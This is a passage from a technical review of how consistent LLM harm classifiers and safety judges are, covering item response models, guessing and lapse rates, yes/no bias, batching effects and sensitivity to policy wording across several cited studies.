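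This comparison exaggerates the benefit of using three traits. The single-trait Rasch model had a log-loss of 0.330, and since it is a special case of the two-parameter model, the two-parameter model's much worse result suggests a fitting problem. Comparing Rasch models with one and three traits is fairer and shows a smaller but still clear improvement, from 0.330 to 0.263.

The copyright requests differed most from the others. The trait for direct requests correlated at 0.79 with the trait for requests in context, but at only 0.45 with the trait for copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the language model has memorised it. A language model that can't recall a song's lyrics passes without having refused on grounds of harm. When they removed the copyright requests, two traits still predicted better than one in all five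 random splits, but the difference was small (0.278 against 0.293). The single-trait model in this test had the two-parameter form that fitted the full data badly, so the remaining difference is weak evidence for a second trait among the other requests.

Stewart and colleagues also looked for items on which equally strict language models from different developers behaved differently. When they measured strictness with a single refusal score, 21 language models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic differed on 13 items. When they used a separate score for each of the three kinds of request, the two groups differed on one. The single score had apparently matched language models that were equally strict overall but not on the kind of request in question. They caution that the separate scores come from the same items being tested, so these scores may hide real differences between developers.

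### How a second trait can look like noise

Suppose half of a group of language models always refuse requests about weapons and always supply song lyrics, and the other half do the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of request, every language model refuses exactly half. A single-trait model would give them all the same θ and predict a 50% chance of refusal on every item, even though each language model always gives the same answer to a given request. It would make the same prediction for language models that decided by coin toss.

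A weaker second trait flattens the curves but doesn't hide the pattern completely. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a neglected second trait adds variation across language models with the same standard deviation, the variances add and the combined standard deviation is √2. The fitted discrimination then falls by about 30%. A researcher with only one response per request could mistake this drop for unreliable answers.

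Repeated runs can separate chance from a stable difference between respondents that the item response model misses. If the fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of refusal and a language model refuses in all 40 runs, chance is not a credible explanation, and the item response model must be missing such a difference. If the language model refuses in about 20 runs, its verdict does vary from run to run. The same requests can show both stable differences and run-to-run variation. Copyright requests formed the most distinct trait in the HarmBench audit, and Larsen's four language models also changed their responses to these requests most often between runs.

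## How to detect guessing

The curves in the last two sections run from 0% to 100%. They assume that a classifier flags almost no request that is harmless enough and almost every request that is harmful enough. Guessing breaks this assumption, because a verdict that ignores the request can be wrong however clear the case. Researchers who study perception allow for this with two extra parameters:

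$$P(\text{harmful}) = g + (1-g-l)\,F(x)$$

Here *x* is how far the request's harm score is above the threshold, in units of noise, and *F* is the normal or logistic curve used earlier. For very harmless requests, *F* is close to 0 and the flag rate levels off at *g*, the lower asymptote. For very harmful ones, it levels off at 1 − *l*, the upper asymptote. The conventional names are guessing rate for *g* and lapse rate for *l* (Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang, 2020, *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process*). A lapse is a failure on a case that the respondent could normally handle, for example because of a sneeze.

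Item response models have the same extension. The three-parameter model adds a lower asymptote *c<sub>j</sub>* to the two-parameter model, and the four-parameter model also adds an upper asymptote *d<sub>j</sub>*:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = c_j + (d_j - c_j)\,\sigma\bigl(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\bigr)$$

This is the earlier curve with *c* = *g* and *d* = 1 − *l*. Setting *d* to 1 gives the three-parameter model, and setting *c* to 0 as well gives the two-parameter model. But these asymptotes belong to one request and describe the responses of many classifiers to that request. To find out whether one classifier guesses, an experimenter needs that classifier's asymptotes across many requests.

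One interpretation of the curve is that the classifier ignores the request in a share *g* + *l* of runs. A pure guesser has *g* + *l* = 1, so the gap between the asymptotes, 1 − *g* − *l*, is zero, *F* drops out, and the flag rate is *g* for every request. Classifier C in the opening example is a pure guesser with *g* = *l* = 0.5. Guessers can also be consistent. A model that always answers "harmful" has *g* = 1 and *l* = 0, and it gives the same verdict in every run. A guesser that answers "harmful" 95% of the time gives matching verdicts in 90.5% of pairs of runs. It would also be right 86% of the time on a benchmark where 90% of the requests are harmful.

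The same curve can arise without any guessing. Pavlech and Martinková derive it in *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* from two steps, in which the respondent first solves the item or fails to, and chance then sometimes changes the recorded answer. If *g* and *l* are both 0.1, a classifier may be ignoring the request and tossing a coin in 20% of runs, or judging every request but reporting the opposite verdict in 10% of runs, because both produce the same flag rates.

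### Why borderline requests are not enough

Borderline requests provide almost no information about *g* or *l*. The table shows three invented classifiers with logistic curves. The second and third curves have a narrower range between their asymptotes, but they are steeper there, which compensates for the narrower range.

| Distance from threshold | No guessing | *g* = *l* = 0.1 | *g* = *l* = 0.25 |
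|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (plainly harmless) | 2% | 11% | 25% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 4 (plainly harmful) | 98% | 89% | 75% |

On the three middle requests, the classifiers differ by less than one percentage point. Telling the first classifier from the third would take tens of thousands of runs of the request at 0.5, but about 30 runs of either extreme request would usually be enough. The test therefore needs both plainly harmless and plainly harmful requests, and people should choose them without looking at the classifier's verdicts. If the experimenter keeps only the requests that the classifier handles well, the asymptotes will look better than they are.

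### Three flags in 100 runs

Suppose a classifier returns "harmful" for a pancake recipe in 3 of 100 runs. The 95% Wilson interval for the flag rate is 1.0% to 8.5%. Because the second term of the formula can't be negative, *g* can't exceed the flag rate, so 8.5% is a reasonable upper limit for *g*.

The true value of *g* could be zero, because a logistic curve with no floor also gives a flag rate of 3% for a request 3.5 units below the threshold. For a request twice as far below, that curve gives 0.1%, so 100 runs would contain no flags about 91% of the time, compared with about 5% of the time if there were a floor of 3%. Nobody knows these distances in advance, so an experimenter has to try increasingly harmless requests and see whether the flag rate keeps falling.

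The flags may also come from something in the recipe. For example, 20 harmless requests, each run 100 times, might produce 60 flags in total. If the flags are spread at about three per request, a floor is a good explanation. If all 60 fall on one request, the classifier is probably reacting to a word or phrase in it.

The other asymptote has to be tested separately, with a plainly harmful request. If the classifier misses it in 5 of 100 runs, *l* is about 5%, and the classifier may be ignoring content in up to about 8% of runs. Such rates matter when harmful requests are rare. If 100 of 10,000 messages are plainly harmful and the rest are plainly harmless, this classifier would flag about 95 harmful messages and 297 harmless ones.

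### What else can produce an asymptote

The name "guessing parameter" implies a cause that can't be inferred from the curve. Shajarisales and colleagues call "guessing rate" a bit of a misnomer even for people, because some theories hold that people never truly guess. Pavlech and Martinková write that in psychological questionnaires, the lower asymptote may reflect pretending rather than guessing, and the upper asymptote may reflect dissimulation.

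A fixed preference for answering "yes" or a policy rule can raise a language model's floor, which is its average flag rate on harmless requests. For example, if the policy tells a classifier to flag any message that names a controlled drug, and 3% of the harmless test requests mention a prescription for one, the floor is 3% even though every verdict follows from the text.

Parsing failures can also create an asymptote. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer some questions with a plus or minus sign. The model added formatting characters, so a strict parser could read only 12.0% of the answers, while a corrected one read 97.5%. In a harm test, a parser that scored unreadable answers as "harmless" would make these failures look like lapses. Dropping unreadable answers can remove the harder cases. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning,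 the strict parser read more of the model's answers on dilemmas where its judgments were firmer (a correlation of 0.50).

### Low ceilings and wrong labels

If responses are scored by whether they agree with a benchmark's reference label, a low upper asymptote may mean that the label is wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used this to search for errors in seven benchmarks. They collected answers from 114 models on 20,986 items, drawn from multiple-choice tests of facts and mathematics and from preference benchmarks, where the task is to pick the better response. Some items concerned safety, but none involved classifying requests as harmful or harmless.

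In Land and Bikel's four-parameter model, the ceiling *d* is the probability that an arbitrarily strong language model matches the reference answer. The fitted ceilings ranked suspicious items poorly because 12,357 of the 19,164 items in the fit had a ceiling above 0.999. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, with the ceiling fixed at 1 and then at 0, and compared how well the two curves fit the answers. If the zero-ceiling curve fits better, stronger language models are more likely to reject the reference answer.

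Of the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% were mislabelled. One reference answer about business etiquette in Japan, for example, was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Of the 874 items that the zero-ceiling curve fitted better, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. These percentages depend on labels from GPT-5.4, not humans, and GPT-5.4 combined the judgements of several strong models. The check is therefore partly circular, because the method also relies on disagreement by strong models. Simply counting disagreements among the ten best models did nearly as well, with 91.5% of its top 200 items mislabelled.

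A low ceiling can also come from an ambiguous item or one that is too hard for every model. The method excludes items on which all the generative models agree, which removed many clear safety cases that an experimenter needs to test whether a classifier is guessing. A harm benchmark could use both analyses, to recheck a request's label when many classifiers reject it and to examine a classifier that fails on many clear requests.

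### Five direct tests

Changing the question can show what a verdict depends on. A classifier that flags a borderline request in 60% of runs may be guessing, or its verdict may be uncertain but driven by the request's content. The table lists the expected results of changing the question in each case.

| Change | Guess | Uncertain, content-driven verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the positions of "harmful" and "harmless" | A preference for one position now favours the other verdict | Flag rate stays near 60% |
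| Replace the label words with A and B, using both assignments | A preference for one word disappears or becomes a preference for a letter | Flag rate stays near 60% |
| Ask "Is this safe?" instead of "Is this harmful?" | A classifier that says "yes" 60% of the time now flags 40% | "Yes" falls to 40%, so the flag rate stays at 60% |
| Remove the request's text | Flag rate is the same as with the text | Flag rate differs from that of clear requests |
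| Add an "unsure" option | Use of the option is unrelated to the request | Use is highest for borderline requests |

The first three changes detect a preference for a position or a word, but not a coin toss, which gives 50% under every version of the question. An uncertain classifier whose score lies exactly on the threshold also gives 50% each time, so we need clear requests to tell the two apart, as we did for classifiers B and C in the opening example.

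A classifier may both prefer one answer and respond to the content, and Huang separates the two effects with arithmetic. Let *f*<sub>1</sub> be the flag rate when "yes" means harmful and *f*<sub>2</sub> the rate when "no" means harmful. A preference for "yes" raises *f*<sub>1</sub> and lowers *f*<sub>2</sub>, so it cancels out in *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> − 1, which measures the leaning towards "harmful". The difference *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub> measures the preference for "yes". Rates of 80% and 40% give a leaning of 0.2 and a preference of 0.4. A classifier that answers "yes" in 80% of runs, whichever answer means harmful, has rates of 80% and 20%, so its leaning is zero. On a plainly harmful request, a leaning of zero is strong evidence that the content has no effect.

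Testing a classifier with the request text removed doesn't show on its own whether it is guessing. An empty message is harmless, so a good classifier should rarely flag it. A classifier that flags it 70% of the time has a strong default, but it may still respond correctly to actual requests. The result indicates guessing only if the classifier also flags 70% of clearly harmful requests and 70% of clearly harmless ones. Huang cites earlier work that uses inputs without content to estimate a model's preference among answer words and then corrects for it. This correction could remove a bias, but it couldn't make a guesser's verdicts depend on the request.

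### Yes-no bias in moral judgement

Huang applied several of these changes together in a study of moral dilemmas, so the effect sizes don't carry over directly to harm classification. Ten models, tested in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings, answered questions about 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million runs at temperature 1. Each dilemma included an action that broke a moral rule for the greater good. Huang asked in separate runs whether the model approved of the action and whether it opposed it. Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, and in other versions replaced the two words with letters, numerals or symbols. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because two about veterinary care triggered refusals from some models.

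A model that treats approval and opposition as opposites says "yes" in 50% of runs, averaged over the question about approval and the question about opposition. Huang reports departures from 50% on a scale from −1 (never "yes") to 1 (always "yes"). Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest departure, −0.91 when "yes" came first, which means it said "yes" in about 5% of runs. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed second. These figures imply that it would have said "yes" in about 26% of runs when "no" came first.

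With A and B as labels, Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear preference for approving or rejecting (+0.04, with an interval that includes zero), although it now favoured B. Its apparent tendency to reject was mostly a preference for a word and a position. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the parser could read only 43% of the complete sets of yes/no answers, and the A/B result comes from 11 dilemmas.

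GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off showed the reverse. Its yes/no answers were almost balanced (−0.08, with an interval that includes zero), but when answering with letters it chose the one that stood for "yes" in about 71% of runs. Huang describes this effect, +0.42 on the same scale, as an attachment to the affirmative verdict that the yes/no format had hidden. An aversion to the word "yes" could have cancelled out that attachment in the yes/no format, but the letter format could also have created the preference. The effect also depended on how Huang reversed the question. When the whole question changed, instead of just "approve" becoming "oppose", the effect fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that include zero. A harm study should therefore try more than one reversal, especially since a model may treat "not harmful" and "safe" differently.

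These biases look more like shifted thresholds than guessing. They were largest on dilemmas where the model showed no strong preference and almost vanished where it did. A threshold shift produces this pattern. For example, a shift of 1.5 noise units separates the two flag rates by 64 percentage points at the threshold (82% and 18%) but by only 3 points for a request 5 units above it. Guessing would affect clear and borderline cases equally. A bias toward "yes" can therefore be strong on borderline requests without raising the lower asymptote.

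A model can also appear to ignore content in one answer format but respond to it in another. With reasoning off, Sonnet 4.5 almost always said "no" when "yes" was listed first, yet its free-text decisions correlated at 0.84 with its numerical ratings of the same dilemmas. A useful sixth test would be to ask a model suspected of guessing for a harm rating or a written explanation. If those vary with the severity of the request but the yes/no verdicts don't, the answer format is probably the problem.

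### What an "unsure" answer indicates

An "unsure" option is useful only if a model chooses it when its confidence is low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first answered without a way to abstain, which gave a measure of confidence in each answer. They then answered the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. For GPT-4o, confidence affected abstention about ten times as much as the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant information did.

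The researchers also changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. The abstention rate was 28.2% without intervention, fell to 7.0% when they pushed the activations towards high confidence, and rose to 66.5% when they pushed them towards low confidence. This is good evidence that confidence affects abstention, but the intervention may have acted partly on the tendency to abstain itself, because the researchers built it from questions that differed in the gap between confidence in the best answer and confidence in abstaining.

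The option to abstain was much less effective at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% on all the questions without the option. If its other answers stayed the same, about six in ten abstentions replaced a correct answer. The instructions probably encouraged these abstentions by warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

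Abstention rates also ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models in the main analysis. The researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions. In a later test with stated confidence thresholds, Gemma rarely abstained until they reworded the instructions. A classifier that never answers "unsure" may therefore be unresponsive to the option. Abstention was always the last option in this study, so a preference for one position could also have contributed to the differences between models.

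How the rate of "unsure" answers changes with severity is more informative about a harm classifier than the total number. If a classifier answers "unsure" on 40% of borderline requests and 2% of clear ones, the content of the requests affects its choice. A rate of 20% at every severity suggests that the content has no effect, provided the result holds when the "unsure" option is moved and when the instructions change.

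## How wording, order and context change verdicts

An experimenter can use a crossed design to measure inconsistency separately from other variation. The experimenter writes each request in several equivalent wordings, places each wording in several contexts that should not affect the verdict, and runs every combination several times. Five wordings, four contexts and ten repeats make 200 runs per request. Repeats of one combination show how much verdicts vary when nothing changes, and comparisons between combinations show the effect of wording and context.

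### Splitting the variation

Call each combination of wording and context a condition, and let *p<sub>c</sub>* be the verdict probability in condition *c*. If *p̄* is the average over *K* conditions, a run in a randomly chosen condition returns "harmful" with probability *p̄*. Counting "harmful" as 1 and "harmless" as 0, the variance of that verdict is *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), which splits exactly into two parts:

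$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} p_c(1-p_c) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} (p_c-\bar p)^2$$

The average variance within a condition equals *p̄* minus the average of *p<sub>c</sub>*². The variance of *p<sub>c</sub>* between conditions equals the average of *p<sub>c</sub>*² minus *p̄*². Adding the two cancels the average of *p<sub>c</sub>*² and leaves *p̄* − *p̄*², the total variance.

The entropy identity that Scherrer and colleagues' two measures follow comes from a similar cancellation. For one condition,

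$$KL(p_c\,\|\,\bar p) = -H(p_c) - \sum_y p_c(y)\log \bar p(y)$$

where *y* runs over the possible verdicts. Averaging over conditions replaces *p<sub>c</sub>*(*y*) in the last term with *p̄*(*y*), which turns that term into *H*(*p̄*). The average divergence is therefore the total entropy minus the average entropy within a condition.

The table shows both splits for the three classifiers from the opening example, each of which flagged the borderline request in 10 of 20 runs. Its figures use the observed shares as the true probabilities.

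| Classifier | Verdict probability under each wording | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings | Entropy within wordings | Entropy between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| C | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Both splits identify A as inconsistent, but neither can tell B's uncertainty from C's guessing without clear requests.

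The variance version converts directly into flip rates. The probability that two runs in the same condition disagree is, on average, twice the variance within conditions. For two runs in independently drawn conditions, it is twice the total variance, so the increase in the flip rate is twice the variance between conditions. Entropy works for any number of labels, but it gives more weight to rare verdicts. If a classifier flags a request 2% of the time under one wording and 10% under another, the difference in wording accounts for 2.8% of the variance but 6.8% of the entropy.

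Small samples exaggerate how much verdicts depend on wording. Even if a classifier is equally likely to judge a request harmful under every wording, the observed share of harmful verdicts, *p̂*, will differ between wordings by chance. With many wordings and *n* runs of each, about 1/*n* of the variance in verdicts appears to come from wording, which is 10% with ten runs and a third with three. Subtracting the average of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*n* − 1) from the sample variance of *p̂* across wordings removes this bias. The correction is impossible with one run per wording, because a single run can't show how much verdicts vary when the wording stays the same.

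When every wording is tested in every context, the variance between conditions splits further into an effect of wording, an effect of context and an interaction between them. The interaction can be present even when the other two effects are zero. Suppose a classifier tested on two wordings in two contexts returns "harmful" only for the first wording in the first context and the second wording in the second context. Each wording and each context then gets a "harmful" verdict 50% of the time, although the verdict depends entirely on the combination.

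### Other items in the same prompt

Developers often save money by batching, or putting many items in one prompt, which makes the neighbouring items part of each item's context. Xie and Alanwar measured how often this changes decisions on three tasks of 2,000 items each: rating harm in social-media comments, grading short science answers and predicting the star ratings of reviews. The first task is a harm classification, though of comments rather than requests to an AI system. A comment counted as harmful if the model rated it 2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means insults or harassment aimed at a person.

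Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged each of 2,000 items alone and in batches of 25, using three random partitions of the items. For comparison, Xie and Alanwar renamed the item labels, reworded the instruction, and ran the same prompts one at a time to measure numerical noise. The table shows the range across models.

| Task | Decisions changed by a new partition | Decisions changed by the largest comparison | Difference in points |
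|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in comments | 13.0% to 16.2% | 4.4% to 6.5% | 8.6 to 9.8 |
| Short answers | 10.7% to 21.7% | 4.2% to 8.4% | 6.5 to 13.3 |
| Star ratings | 2.9% to 3.9% | 1.3% to 2.2% | 1.4 to 2.0 |

New neighbours and positions changed two to three times as many harm and grading decisions as a trivial prompt change did. Numerical noise alone changed 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on the same two tasks. Star ratings were more stable because most reviews were clearly positive or negative, and the models separated them almost perfectly.

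Batching also changed decisions in a moderation system for Chinese video comments, which used a closed model and put 16 comments in each prompt. On two public test sets, batching changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions, while two runs of the same batches differed on 1.7% and 1.5%.

A check of accuracy would probably miss changes in individual verdicts caused by batching. On harm and grading, batching changed the five main models' AUROC against human labels by only −0.033 to +0.010. Two equally accurate sets of verdicts can still disagree, because they may be wrong about different items. If each set is wrong 30% of the time, they could disagree on 0% to 60% of items. GLM-4 flagged 48% of the harm comments both alone and in batches, yet about 16% of its individual decisions differed. Other models changed in overall strictness. Gemma-4, for example, flagged 49% of comments alone and 31% in batches.

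All the models picked the most probable token each time, so reruns of the same prompt barely varied. Nearly all the measured variation is therefore between contexts, as it is for classifier A. This setting could exaggerate inconsistency, because a probability that moves from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a full flip. Near-ties explain only part of the result, though. Xie and Alanwar called a model unsure of an item if it gave the positive decision a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 when judging the item alone. On harm and grading, verdicts on these items flipped between partitions 14% to 38% of the time, but verdicts on the other items still flipped 6% to 21% of the time.

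### Order, slot and membership

A new partition of items into batches changes three things: which other items share the prompt (membership), the item's own position (slot) and the order of its neighbours. Xie and Alanwar separated their effects by changing some and keeping others fixed. A new partition changed 14.9% of Qwen3-8B's decisions on harm. Reordering the whole batch, which keeps the membership, changed 12.8%, so the main effect of membership accounts for the remaining 2.1 points. Keeping the slot but replacing the neighbours changed 13.0%, so the main effect of the slot accounts for 1.9 points. The other 10.9 points come mostly from the order of the neighbours, with a smaller part from the interaction of slot and membership.

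The same subtraction works for the latent scores in a threshold model. Across the five models and two tasks, order accounted for 42% to 69% of the difference between partitions, the slot for 9% to 32%, and membership for 1% to 25% (15% on average). The interaction averaged 7%. The share for order also includes numerical noise, because that noise is present in every comparison.

The evidence for an effect of batch membership was borderline at first. The results passed a test that Xie and Alanwar had fixed before the runs, but their measure gave too much weight to the first slot, where reordering the other items changed only 4.0% of decisions, compared with about 10% to 12% elsewhere. With corrected weights, the results passed or failed depending on how they estimated the effect of order. A later experiment that judged every batch in nine different orders was more precise. It put membership's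 share at 11% to 22%, and none of its ten confidence intervals included zero.

The first slot is probably steadier because the model writes that verdict before any other. By the twelfth item, its input includes the eleven verdicts it has already written. To test their influence, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it judged a target item and replaced parts of the prompt or answer with material from another batch. Replacing only the earlier verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the text of the neighbouring items changed 9% to 26%. So a classifier's verdict on one comment can depend on the verdicts it has just given to unrelated comments.

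Smaller batches help only a little. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those made when each item was classified alone, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty items per prompt.

### Why small shifts flip many verdicts

In Xie and Alanwar's threshold model, the share of decisions that flip grows with the square root of the variance that comes from context, so ten times as much variance produces only about three times as many flips. As noted earlier, 4.5% of decisions flip when context accounts for 1% of the variance, and 14.4% flip when it accounts for 10%.

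The reason is that a small shift in score flips only requests whose distance from the threshold is smaller than the shift. Doubling the shift doubles the width of that zone and so roughly doubles the number of flips, but it quadruples the variance. More exactly, suppose an item's scores in two contexts follow a normal distribution with correlation 1 − *D*, where *D* is the share of the variance that comes from the context. If the threshold is at the median, the chance of a flip is

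$$\frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}$$

and the approximation is good when *D* is small. The loss of accuracy, by contrast, is roughly proportional to *D* itself, which helps explain why batching hardly affects AUROC.

Harm classifiers usually flag far fewer than half of all messages, so their thresholds lie away from the median score. Moving a threshold from the median to *h* standard deviations away multiplies the approximate flip rate by *e*<sup>−*h*²/2</sup>. If a classifier flags 10% of messages, changing a context that accounts for 1% of the score variance flips about 2.0% of decisions, compared with 4.5% if the threshold were at the median. But half of the flips in that 2.0% remove a flag, so about one in ten flagged messages would lose its flag under the new context, compared with about one in 22 if the threshold were at the median.

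The threshold model predicts patterns that Xie and Alanwar did not use to fit it. Depending on the language model and task, 24.5% to 49.9% of items received mixed decisions across six batches, and the predictions were off by an average of 0.4 percentage points. The errors grew with more batches. Across fifteen, the share of items with mixed decisions was 1.8 percentage points higher than predicted. This suggests that context affects some items more than others, whereas the threshold model assumes it affects all items equally.

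### What voting leaves

Judging each batch in several orders and taking the majority verdict for each item removes only some of the flips between partitions. When Xie and Alanwar tested this on harm and grading tasks, 71% to 76% of the flips remained with three orders, 60% to 69% with five, and 52% to 60% with nine. Using nine orders takes nine times as many model calls as using one.

Combining verdicts from several orders of the same batch removes only some of the flips, partly because reordering does not change which items are in the batch, so any effect of those particular neighbours remains. Flips also fall only with the square root of the number of scores averaged, so averaging nine scores divides the variance from the context by nine but the flips by only about three. A majority vote does worse than an average because it ignores how far each score is from the threshold. According to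 the fitted model, a majority over nine orders would leave 42% to 45% of the flips even if membership had no main effect.

Voting over completely new batches also averages out the effect of which items share a batch, but batched verdicts differ systematically from verdicts on single items. One random batch disagreed with single-item judgement on 16.0% of decisions on average, and the majority vote of fifteen batches disagreed on 12.6%. Choosing a new threshold so that batches flagged as many items as single-item judgement did reduced this to 10.4%, so most of the disagreement is about which items to flag rather than how many.

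A model's verdict on an item judged alone may be wrong. Where it differed from the majority verdict across fifteen batches, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten model-task combinations. Judging one item per prompt removes the influence of other items, which is useful even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

Classifying one message per prompt costs much less if the provider discounts text that many prompts share. Suppose a policy has 1,000 tokens, each message has 100, and repeated text costs a tenth of the usual price. Each message then costs the equivalent of 200 full-price input tokens, compared with 1,100 without the discount. In a batch of 25 without the discount, each message costs 140.

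### Equivalent policy wordings

Weng and colleagues, whose judges labelled records of AI agents' actions, varied the safety policy instead of the neighbouring items. Three of their rewrites were meant to preserve the policy's meaning. One changed the sentence structure, one replaced words with equally strong ones, and one moved exceptions to the front. They also compared a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. They kept the temperature at zero throughout.

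Each record received three identical reruns under the original policy and one run under each rewrite. The excess flip rate in the table is the share of verdicts that changed under the equivalent rewrites minus the rate at which identical reruns disagreed.

| Judge | Disagreement between identical reruns | Excess flips, equivalent rewrites | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
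| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. DeepSeek and Haiku were most sensitive to moving the exceptions (9.1% and 6.4%), and Gemini was most sensitive to sentence structure (10.4%). Gemini's 7.6% excludes outputs with no readable verdict, and counting those as flips would raise it to 26.6%.

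Wording may still affect GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts despite its negative figure. If the verdict probability is *p*<sub>1</sub> under the original and *p*<sub>2</sub> under the rewrite, subtracting the original's rerun rate leaves (1 − 2*p*<sub>1</sub>)(*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>). A rewrite that moves the probability from 0.6 to 0.9 gives −6 points, because it makes the verdict steadier as well as shifting it. Repeating runs under both wordings solves this, because subtracting the average of the two rerun rates leaves (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)², which can never be negative and is 9 points here. Weng and colleagues also used the majority of the three reruns as each record's reference verdict. If they counted flips against that majority, which is steadier than a single run, their subtraction removed too much noise and understated the excess.

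Switching from the strict to the lenient policy flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, and 515 of the 516 flips went from unsafe to safe. This is good evidence that the judges read the policy. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges cannot tell meaningful changes from meaningless ones and respond to both with comparable strength. Their figures don't support the second claim, because the policy change flipped several times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did. The figures better support the narrower finding that wording changes some verdicts it shouldn't.

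Weng and colleagues also classified flips as explainable if the case was ambiguous to human labellers or the rewrite had shifted the policy's emphasis, and as unreasonable if the case was clear and the rewrite equivalent. Between 53% and 72% of flips were explainable, and 18% to 43% were unreasonable, which is the range given earlier as an upper bound.

This share is also hard to interpret. Half the sampled cases were clear and three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so if flips were scattered at random, about 30% of them would be unreasonable. The shares for Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6-sol were all between 29% and 31%. GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts changed no more often under equivalent rewrites than in identical reruns, so rerun noise could account for its whole share. DeepSeek's 43% is more informative because its flips fell on clear cases under equivalent rewrites more often than chance would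 suggest.

The excess flip rate on clear cases is better evidence because it subtracts the noise. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, all of them significant. But these results depend on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess of the four main judges under the first base policy but the largest under a second.

### Who decides that two wordings are equivalent?

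Weng and colleagues asked three annotators to compare each rewrite with the original on six points: how binding its language was, what it covered, its exceptions, who bore the burden of proof, the default verdict and the implied risk threshold. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that none of the six had changed. About 97% passed at the first attempt, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

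This procedure is stricter than most, but it compares the meaning of the texts rather than how people apply them. Annotators can agree that moving a policy's exceptions to the front leaves its content unchanged, while people who apply the new version give those exceptions more weight. A direct test would give the two versions to separate groups of human reviewers and compare their verdicts on the same cases. If the reviewers' verdicts also shifted, the rewrite would have changed the policy in practice, and a model judge that shifted in the same way would not be making an error specific to models. For an actual moderation policy, the people who settle disputes about its meaning should also help decide whether the versions are equivalent, since annotators may not know which distinctions those people consider important.

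Ambiguity in the harm prompt is unlikely to explain most of the effect of context in Xie and Alanwar's results. That prompt said only that the comments came from social media, so a model could have read neighbouring comments as part of the same discussion, where an insult may mean something different. But the prompts for grading and star ratings told the model to treat each item on its own, and decisions changed about as often on grading as on harm.

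Overly cautious rewrites, which barely differ from the original, also distort the result by making a judge look more consistent than it is.

### Wording compared with the choice of judge

Wording may matter less than the choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares several sources of variation in safety classification. Three judges labelled 141 responses as safe or unsafe. Four chat models had written the responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Each judge labelled each response eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls.

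Messing modelled each verdict as the sum of an overall mean, separate effects for the item, wording, temperature and judge, their pairwise interactions, and leftover noise. The interaction between item and judge accounted for the largest share of the variance, at 43.9%. This means that judges disagree about which responses are unsafe, beyond any difference in how many they flag. Wording accounted for about 4%, and temperature also contributed little.

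These percentages are shares of a total variance of only about 0.056, because 94% of the verdicts were "safe". Each factor adds disagreement equal to twice the variance it contributes, so two judges would disagree about 5 percentage points more often than two runs of one judge. Using two wordings would add only about half a percentage point. An increase of 5 points is large when judges flag only about 6% of responses.

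The size of the judge effect depends on the analysis. The share of the item-by-judge interaction rises from 44% to 87% on a logistic scale. In a check with different judges, the share was 60.6% for three frontier models, 28.3% for three open-weight models and 23.8% for the original set. The figure for wording is a lower bound because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the alternative instructions, and its paraphrases may be more alike than instructions written by different people.

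These estimates can also guide spending when the aim is to estimate the overall share of unsafe responses. Messing projected that three wordings and three judges, with one run of each combination, would cut the standard error by 49% compared with a single run by one judge under one wording, at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost. A pilot study still needs repeats to separate inconsistency from ordinary variation, but after that they add little to the precision of an average.

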